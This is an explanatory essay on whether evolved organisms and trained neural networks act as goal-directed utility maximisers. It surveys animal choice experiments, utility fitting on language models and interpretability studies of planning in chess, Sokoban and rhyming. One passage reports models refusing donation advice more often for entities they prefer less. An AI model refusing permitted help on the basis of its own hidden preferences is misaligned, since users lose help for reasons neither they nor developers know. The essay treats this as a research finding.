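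Natural selection can fail to produce the best outcome when individuals compete. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, each would get about as much light and grow less wood, but a single short tree among tall ones would be shaded. Selection therefore favours height even though all the trees end up worse off. Genetics can also prevent the best outcome. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, consider a trait that is best in individuals with two different versions of a gene. On average, only half the offspring of two such parents inherit both versions, so selection cannot give the best trait to everyone.

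Selection can give an organism a nearly optimal trait without the organism optimising anything. The spines of a cactus protect it from animals, but the cactus did not compare them with other defences. Conversely, a couple who use contraception may choose very carefully to get the outcomes they want, but fitness is not one of them. Similarly, training can optimise an AI system's network without producing a network that is itself an optimiser.

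Okasha also requires "unity of purpose" before we treat an organism as an agent, meaning that its traits evolved because they served a single goal. Some plants don't meet this condition because they inherit their mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, only from the mother. A mitochondrial gene can therefore spread by stopping the plant from making pollen, even if the plant would leave more offspring by making pollen. Wilson replies that people also have conflicting aims and we still call them agents, so unity may be a matter of degree.

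Some biologists go further than Okasha and claim that all organisms have a real capacity for goal-directed activity that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. *Biological agency* criticises this view as theoretically flawed and unsupported by current biology.

### Choices without a brain

Choice experiments test animals more directly, because they do not require a theory of what is best for the animal. If each food has a fixed utility, an animal's preference between two foods should not depend on whether a third is available. Economists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. (It is not the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.)

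Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested the condition on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that can grow large enough to see and has no neurons. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. When it chose between two foods at a time, its preferences were transitive. But its preference between two foods shifted when the researchers added a third, worse one.

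People make similar choices, as *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* points out, and *Decision-making without a brain* says that starlings, honeybees and grey jays do too. Shops use one version, the *decoy effect*. Suppose a customer cannot decide between a cheap camera and a better but more expensive one. If the shop adds a third camera that costs as much as the better one but takes worse pictures, the customer is more likely to buy the better one.

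The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also violates transitivity. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces its inconsistent choices between smells to single sensory neurons, where one smell can alter the response to another. This interaction explains the inconsistencies, and it is a shorter description than the utility function an observer could construct by making utility depend on every smell present.

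Other animals have done better on these tests. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, let male fruit flies choose between females from several inbred lines. The males ranked the lines in a consistent order, and their choices brought them more offspring. The ranking largely persisted when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or sense of smell. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports a similar result for a species of fish. The females may be using a simple rule that compares each male with themselves. An earlier experiment on túngara frogs was inconclusive. Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which choose nests together, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in some situations.

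These results conflict less than they seem to. The fruit flies, the fish and the slime mould all passed a test of transitivity. The slime mould failed the stricter test, in which the set of options changes, but an organism can fail that test and still choose well overall. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which researchers offered slime moulds 11 foods, none of which had their ideal ratio of protein to carbohydrate. The slime moulds spread themselves over several of the foods and came close to the ideal ratio.

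The same kind of anomaly appears in a cell without neurons, in bees and in people. The convergence claim would gain support if inconsistency faded as brains became more powerful, but these studies show no sign of a strong trend in that direction. Researchers could have missed a weak trend, because they have tested few species, often in quite different ways.

### Outcome devaluation

A consequentialist agent changes its choice when the value of the predicted outcome changes. Psychologists test for this with *outcome devaluation*, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in work published in 1981.

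1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat the pellets and then injects a drug that makes it feel sick. After a few rounds the rat refuses them.
3. The experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and counts how often the rat presses.

The last step has to take place without food. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now brings food it dislikes, and would stop even if it had not predicted this. Without pellets, it can press less only by combining two things it has learned: that the lever delivers pellets and, later, that pellets are disgusting. The experimenter also needs a comparison group of rats that became sick after eating a different food, since illness might make any rat less active.

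Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less if the food they had worked for was the one that made them sick. So at least some of a rat's behaviour fits the mechanism claim. A rat that keeps pressing as before, even though it would leave the pellets uneaten, is acting from habit. The sight of the lever triggers the press, and the value of the pellets no longer affects whether the rat presses.

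Longer training can turn goal-directed action into habit. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 rewards in training pressed the lever less after the reward was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Later experiments by Henry Yin and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of control depend on neighbouring parts of a brain region called the striatum. Rats with damage to one part remained sensitive to the outcome even after long training, while rats with damage to the other acted from habit.

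Long training may not always have this effect. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it in people. But the results in rats still show that getting better at a task does not always make an agent more consequentialist. A habit takes less computation than a prediction and is worth relying on as long as the outcome keeps its value, as the theory of resource rationality would suggest. The convergence claim may still hold for agents that constantly face new situations, because habits don't help in those.

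### Looking for utility in the brain

Devaluation experiments show that a rat takes account of how much it currently wants a food, but not that its brain measures food, water and safety on a single scale, as a utility function does. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that many neuroscientists expected to find such a scale because they thought consistent choices required one. However, a table of stored choices could be just as consistent without a common scale.

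In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published evidence that monkeys' brains contain a scale of this kind. They offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded neurons in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region behind the eyes. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple, we can infer that a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it, and look for neurons whose activity follows that exchange rate. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of neurons found in such experiments. Some encoded the value of one of the juices on offer, some encoded which juice the monkey chose, and others encoded the value of whatever it chose, so they would respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple.

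Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that, unlike the slime mould's choices, the monkeys' neural response to a juice did not depend on which other juice was available. Brain scans of people also suggest that the brain values different goods in a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites a study in which activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces, though the paper goes on to argue against a common currency.

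The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that none of this evidence can support or refute an economic model. They held that these models predict choices and make no claims about the brain, so only choices can count as evidence. A brain scan might inspire a better model, but economists would still have to judge it by the choices it predicts. This position is consistent for an economist who makes only the representation and prediction claims. It doesn't support inferring from the success of economics that minds contain utilities, because it gives up the mechanism claim.

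### The case against value signals

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not normally compute economic value. They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value. But a juice that a monkey likes also makes it more alert and more eager to move, so a neuron that responds to alertness or eagerness to move would seem to encode value.

They also describe how an animal could choose well without values. It could learn a policy directly, becoming more likely to repeat choices that turn out well. The monkey's tendency to choose grape juice will then be stronger the more it likes the juice, and a neuron that tracks this tendency will again seem to encode value. But the tendency is specific to one kind of choice. Unlike a utility, it would not let the monkey compare grape juice with an alternative it has never been offered alongside the juice.

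One way to answer them is to interfere with the neurons and see whether choices change. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex altered monkeys' choices, and concludes that the values encoded there help cause choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, argue that the region also helps compare the values. These results are evidence against the idea that the signals are merely a by-product of excitement. They are weaker evidence against policy learning, because stimulating neurons that encode a learned tendency would also change choices.

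Experiments that switch the region off have given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats still chose normally when the middle part of the region was inactivated. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, other studies of damage to the region conflict, and neurons in several other parts of the brain also encode value. If those parts can stand in for one another, like Filan's two tidying robots, an animal could choose normally after losing one of them even if that part had played a role.

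Older evidence comes closer to separating the two accounts. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes experiments in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to a smell that signalled a certain juice, but responded less after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. A fixed tendency to approach the smell should not weaken until the animal has tried the juice again and found it less rewarding, whereas an estimate of current value should fall at once. But every animal has been full many times before, and it may have learned separate policies for when it is hungry and when it is full. A stricter experiment would spoil the juice in a way the animal had never experienced, as Adams and Dickinson did with their pellets, and record the neurons before the animal could choose again.

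## Choice experiments on language models

A language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Researchers can ask a model to choose between almost any two things they can describe in a sentence, which isn't possible with monkeys. They can also ask each question in a new conversation, so the model can't look back at its earlier answers and match new ones to them.

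### Fitting utilities to answers

In a typical experiment, researchers describe two outcomes in a prompt, label them A and B, and ask the model which it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter reply. Models' replies are partly random, so researchers ask each question several times. They also swap the order of the outcomes, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

They then fit a *random utility model*, which treats each outcome's utility as a number that fluctuates from one answer to the next. In a common version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

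P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a variable following the standard bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1, falls below z.

Suppose every variance is 1/2, so the denominator is 1. A model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, which puts the horse's average utility 1 above the kayak's. It picks the kayak over $10 69% of the time, which puts the kayak 0.5 above the money. The horse is then 1.5 above the money, so the model should pick the horse over the money 93% of the time. If it does so only half the time, the prediction is wrong.

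500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. Researchers fit the utilities to some of these pairs and check the predictions on others, called *held-out* pairs. Accurate predictions on held-out pairs support more than the representation claim, but they support the prediction claim only for more questions of the same kind.

### The claim that utilities emerge with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made the first major claim that language models acquire utilities as they get larger. The study tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones on 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The fitted utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately.

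Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of completeness. Decisiveness is not quite what the completeness axiom requires, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also has complete preferences. A forced choice cannot distinguish indifference from the gap in preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to add a dollar to one option and see whether the model now prefers it.

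The evidence on transitivity is more direct. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three pairwise comparisons are cycles.

To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes, and the gap shrank as models became larger. The same happened with lotteries that didn't state probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each seemed. Across models, the correlation between this gap and scores on a broad knowledge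 test was about −0.68.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions with free-form answers, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The experiment doesn't establish this claim about mechanism, because whatever produced a model's one-letter answers could also have produced its longer ones without using a utility.

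### Order, forced choices and training

When they had no clear favourite between two outcomes, OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to answer A and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither", rather than as evidence that the models have no preferences. If a model always answers A, averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%. They found that averaging this way made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out answers, which is good evidence for their interpretation in those cases.

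Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny favouring any country if asked outright. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with two answer scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which has no midpoint, but consistently valued all the lives equally on a five-point scale, which has a neutral midpoint.

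The way the exchange rate is defined can also exaggerate a slight leaning. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, a rate of ten to one means that their values of *b* differ by a × ln 10, or 2.3a. When a model pays little attention to the number of lives, *a* is small, and a tiny difference between countries then produces an enormous exchange rate. A slight leaning could still matter if a model had to send the only ambulance to one of two people. But "ten to one" suggests a much stronger preference than the answers need imply.

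Another objection is that the answers come from training. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people approve of, so a model that chooses saving a dying child over receiving a horse may just be giving the approved answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that overlapping training text is why. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

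The preferences could still be real, since people also learn much of what they want from others. For forecasts about AI, the origin of a preference matters less than whether it affects what the model does besides answering such questions.

### Making an outcome better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the fitted preferences using the same forced-choice format. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better variations on each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times.

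As an outcome improves, a model should choose it at least as often against any given alternative. Ajayi and colleagues counted how many of the curves of choice frequency never fell. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, each with and without *reasoning* (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
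| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict, because a curve that rises from 10% to 90% fails if it dips by two percentage points on the way. It is also lenient, because a model passes if it picks the outcome every time, however bad the version. The percentages therefore do not directly measure how coherent a model is, but they do show that the fitted preferences generalise less well than the earlier results suggested.

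Both studies can be right. An asteroid and a kayak are so far apart in utility that a rough ranking is enough to predict the model's choice. Two versions of the same outcome are much closer, so errors that hardly affect the first comparison can reverse the second.

### Testing the axioms

Other researchers have chosen questions that test particular axioms. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, began with how a model chooses a single *token*, a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible token *i* a score u<sub>i</sub>, and chooses it with probability

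P(i) = e<sup>u<sub>i</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ e<sup>u<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup>

The *temperature* τ controls how random the choice is. If A scores 1 more than B and τ is 1, the model picks A in 73% of the cases where it picks A or B. This way of choosing is Ortega and Braun's rule with an even default and β = 1/τ. Buchanan and Foster prove that it is equivalent to a random utility model in which the scores are the utilities.

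By itself, this is another empty representation claim, since it is equally true of a network that writes gibberish. The scores can change completely whenever the prompt changes, so Buchanan and Foster checked whether the scores behave like stable utilities when the same investments appear in different prompts.

In one study, 12 models chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. One question might offer a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. Suppose that utility is the expected return minus λ times the square of the standard deviation, where λ measures aversion to risk. The options then score 0.05 − 0.01λ and 0.12 − 0.04λ, so a model takes the safer one if its λ is above about 2.3. The same λ can be used to predict the model's choice between any other two investments.

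The models did very well on tests of whether they ranked investments transitively, responded smoothly to gradual changes and preferred higher returns at the same risk. All were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an investment to a different place on the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change its utility. The slime mould failed the same kind of test when researchers offered it a third food. Buchanan and Foster found that moving or adding investments affected the strength of the models' preferences more than their order, so it altered choices only when two options were nearly equal.

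This is some of the better evidence for the prediction claim because the options varied in only two known respects, but it covers only a very narrow setting.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. Tak and colleagues then studied how one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose between a safe option and a gamble. It switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average winnings exceeded the safe amount. Offered a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100, such a model takes the gamble, because it pays $10 on average.

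Expected utility theory does not require an agent to maximise its average winnings. Bernoulli's beggar could sell his lottery ticket for less than its average value and still maximise expected utility. The model may have treated the question as an arithmetic exercise in maximising money. Its choices also changed easily with the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to feel angry, it took some gambles whose average winnings were lower than the certain sum.

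Much milder hints also affect what models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between ordinary and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium one when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Some of this is reasonable, because a shopper buying a treat wants something different. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify. People show similar effects.

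### Rankings that appear only in averages

The clearest failures of transitivity come from moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, all without reasoning. The models were shown pairs of violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which was worse. Each model answered six sets of questions, ranging from severe violations to mild ones, and answered each set again with the order of every pair reversed, which gave 60 sets of answers.

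In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more frequent choice in every pair. This is far more than chance would produce, because seven principles make 21 pairs and only about one in 400 of the possible patterns of answers matches a ranking. Only eight sets met a stricter standard, in which the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and six meeting the stricter standard.

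The rankings also depended on the order of the options. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed which pairs contradicted it. Some of these changes may be small, since swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a change, but in one case Grok's ranking was almost reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had transitive preferences, and their rankings were nearly the same. Averaged preferences can be transitive even if the preferences in every individual set are not. Suppose that with one order of presentation, a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. With the other order, it picks A over C 90% of the time, C over B 70% and B over A 60%. The preferences are cyclic in both cases. On average, however, the model picks A over B 65% of the time, A over C 65% and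 C over B 55%, which gives the ranking A, C, B.

The finding is a problem for Mazeika and colleagues, who also averaged over both orders. Averaging is sensible if the order matters only when the model is indifferent, which their results on held-out answers support, but misleading if the model ranks the options differently in each order. Researchers can check which is true by fitting utilities to each order separately before combining them.

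Transitivity in the averages can still help predict averages, as Becker's example of random shoppers showed. It would help someone forecast the advice a chatbot will give across a million users, but not how a model will respond to a particular prompt.

### Whether preferences affect the work

In Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats pressed a lever less once the food it delivered disgusted them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a similar effect in seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

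They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas, three about saving lives (grouped by religion, nationality or animal species) and one about government policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and no model fell below 88.9% in any area. This is much better than guessing, but to support the claim about prediction, the utilities must also be compared with simpler rules. The questions about lives included numbers, so the rule "save more lives" might predict many of the answers.

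Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

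If the preferred outcome motivated better work, those pieces should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

This result could mean that the models were already doing their best, or that the judges couldn't recognise better writing. To check, Zhou and Ackerman kept the sponsor's promise the same and added a plain request for effort to one of the prompts. The pieces written with this request won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Reports on technical failures became about 66 words longer with the request, but only about two words longer with a preferred outcome. The models could do better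 work and the judges could recognise it, so neither explanation accounts for why preferred outcomes didn't help.

The sponsor did have some effect on the models. When the promised outcome was harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may reflect that training rather than a ranking of outcomes.

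### What the null result leaves open

The confidence interval extends to 53.6%, so a small effect could remain. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional. In *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of the study, one commenter admits that it is hard to put human lives at stake realistically in an essay task. A reply points out that a more explicit prompt would reveal to the models what the experimenter wanted, which would affect their work for a different reason.

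The control is also limited, because a request for effort is an instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. The result shows that the quality of the work can change, but not that it would change if the model wanted the prize. A conscientious surgeon operates equally carefully on patients she likes and dislikes, but her preferences still affect whom she invites to dinner. Similarly, a model's preferences might influence which tool it uses or whose request it refuses, even if they do not influence how well it writes.

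Zhou and Ackerman are therefore right that coherent choices are not evidence of incentives. But their results do not fully support their claim that these preferences do not act as incentives, because they tested only one kind of behaviour and did not include the latest frontier models.

Other behaviour follows preferences more closely. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured the preferences of five frontier models over 72 entities that might receive donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked each model which of two entities to support. The correlation between a model's preferences and its advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. This is not very surprising, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective.

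The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models were more likely to refuse to give donation advice about entities they preferred less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user could therefore get less help for reasons neither the user nor the developer knows about.

Slama and colleagues also gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no effect. The differences were below one percentage point. On harder tasks that required several steps and software tools, they found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

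One suggested explanation is that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences. If so, that influence could return when the training is weaker or the situation is ambiguous. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a ranking but not to direct the model's work. The two explanations have different implications for safety, and the experiment does not distinguish them. It also kept reasoning to a minimum, so it provides little evidence about what a model would do after thinking about the prize.

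Games avoid the problem of effort, because the player only has to choose a move. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict choices in the last round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would make for themselves. So models' answers and behaviour can differ even in a simple choice.

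One response is to infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely unknown facts are and what it would decide, then work out how bad each outcome would have to be for those decisions to be optimal. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having an infection and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected loss, it must count a missed infection as at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The same ratio should then predict its recommendations for other patients. Asking for the probabilities separately makes it easier to tell an unusual goal from a mistaken belief, although the model's stated probabilities may not be the ones that affect its decision.

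### Size and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, but newer results do not show a simple trend with size. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning. The smallest model with reasoning also did better than either of the larger ones without it.

The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger, since Tak and colleagues found the same effect with different questions and other families of models. Models may do better on gambles partly because they recognise a textbook problem and apply the textbook method. That explanation works less well for Ajayi and colleagues' outcomes, which do not resemble standard exercises. A model that writes out its reasons may be more likely to notice that one outcome is an improved version of another.

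For the convergence claim to hold, models must act on their preferences as well as give better answers to questions about them. When Zhou and Ackerman allowed their models to reason before writing essays, a preferred outcome still made no difference to the quality of the essays. So making a model's choices more coherent need not increase the influence of its preferences on what it does.

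## Evidence of planning and goals inside neural networks

Anyone with the code of a traditional chess program can find the part that scores positions, but a neural network has no such line of code. The network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer, and training adjusts the millions or billions of settings that control each step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that developers of language models do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

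To show that the mechanism claim is true of a network, researchers would have to find activations that represent the predicted outcome of an action, and others that represent how good that outcome would be. They would then have to alter each of these and show that the network's choice changes to match the altered prediction or evaluation. Any other change in the choice proves little, because damage to almost any part of a network affects its behaviour.

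### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as the move the network will make five steps later. Researchers record the activations in thousands of situations, label each record with the fact, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test records, the activations contain that information.

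A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The information may be a by-product that could be removed without changing the network's output. A complicated probe might also work out the answer itself from other information in the network. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple, and often compare them with probes that see only the network's input.

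To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some of the activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the output shifts towards that of the second run. They can also add a pattern to the activations (*steering*) or set some activations to zero. These experiments resemble those in which electrically stimulating a monkey's brain altered its choices, but with a network, researchers can change any activation and repeat the experiment exactly.

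### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. Given a position, the network assigns each legal move a probability in a single pass. Even without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might achieve this by looking ahead, or by recognising good moves from patterns in the current position.

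Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

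The researchers changed each position slightly, in a way that affected the network's preferred move, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In a middle layer, copying the activations for the square where the *third* move would land was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, would lower it only to about 37%.

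The network also has a connection that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The connection's strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, and setting it alone to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network can look ahead, but the puzzles don't show how often it does. In 83% of them, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.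 The network also doesn't always act on what it foresees. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned habits can override its look-ahead.

The network's choice therefore depends, at least sometimes, on its representations of future moves. It is less clear how the network evaluates those moves, because the activations on h4 might encode the rook's move, the value of that move or both.

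### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull, so a careless move can make the level impossible, for example by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays. Several researchers have studied one kind of network that learns to play the game well by trial and error, with no built-in simulation of it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first follow an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one that works. The arrows became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

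Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. Along the short route, they added the pattern that the probe reads as "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the right direction. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, and it pushed a box along the long route 80.6% of the time. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

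Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the network's representation of a box's direction, the box moved in the intended direction in 49% of cases. Some of the failures were moves that would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

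The agent also sometimes walks in circles early in a level, although every step lowers its score by a tenth of a point. Its plan improves faster than usual while it circles, and making it wait six steps at the start removes about three-quarters of the early circles, so it seems to be circling to gain time to plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any activations that represented the value of a plan, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and pick the best.

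A later paper from the same group reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its planned moves in 59 "path channels", most of which represent movement in a single direction. Erasing what these channels had stored reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They could also follow the planning step by step:

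1. The network marks the beginnings of paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the last step, both paths stayed active.

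The researchers interpret the strength of a path's activation as a kind of value. On this basis they call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This value differs from the training reward. Training deducts a tenth of a point for each step, but longer paths do not have weaker activations. The network tends to choose short paths only because they join up sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two paths.

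Of the networks described here, this one comes closest to satisfying the mechanism claim. It represents future moves, discards those that fail and acts on the rest. But its "value" seems to indicate only whether a path connects a box to a target, which is narrower than how good the result would be. The interventions also changed the route rather than the goal. None made the network push boxes away from targets, whereas reversing the sign of a chess program's scores makes it play to lose.

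### Rhymes in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes prepares the rhyme before starting the second line, instead of looking for one at the end of the line. TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, an interview with one of the researchers, gives the example of the word "rabbit", which the model selected before it wrote the rest of the line. Activations for possible rhymes appeared at the line break. The researchers could change the ending by suppressing these activations and adding ones for a different word, but only at the line break.

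Their method requires a lot of extra training for each model. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching instead, which let them test 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable settings). A typical prompt began a couplet with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and left the model to write the second line. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme fairly well, although it was on average eight tokens away.

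Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a version of the line that ended in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, and most of the effect came from five of the components that carry information between words. In the other 13 models, it had almost no effect. Those models seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it, since in most of them replacing the activations at that word did change the ending. The probes had therefore found information at the line break that most of the models did not use there.

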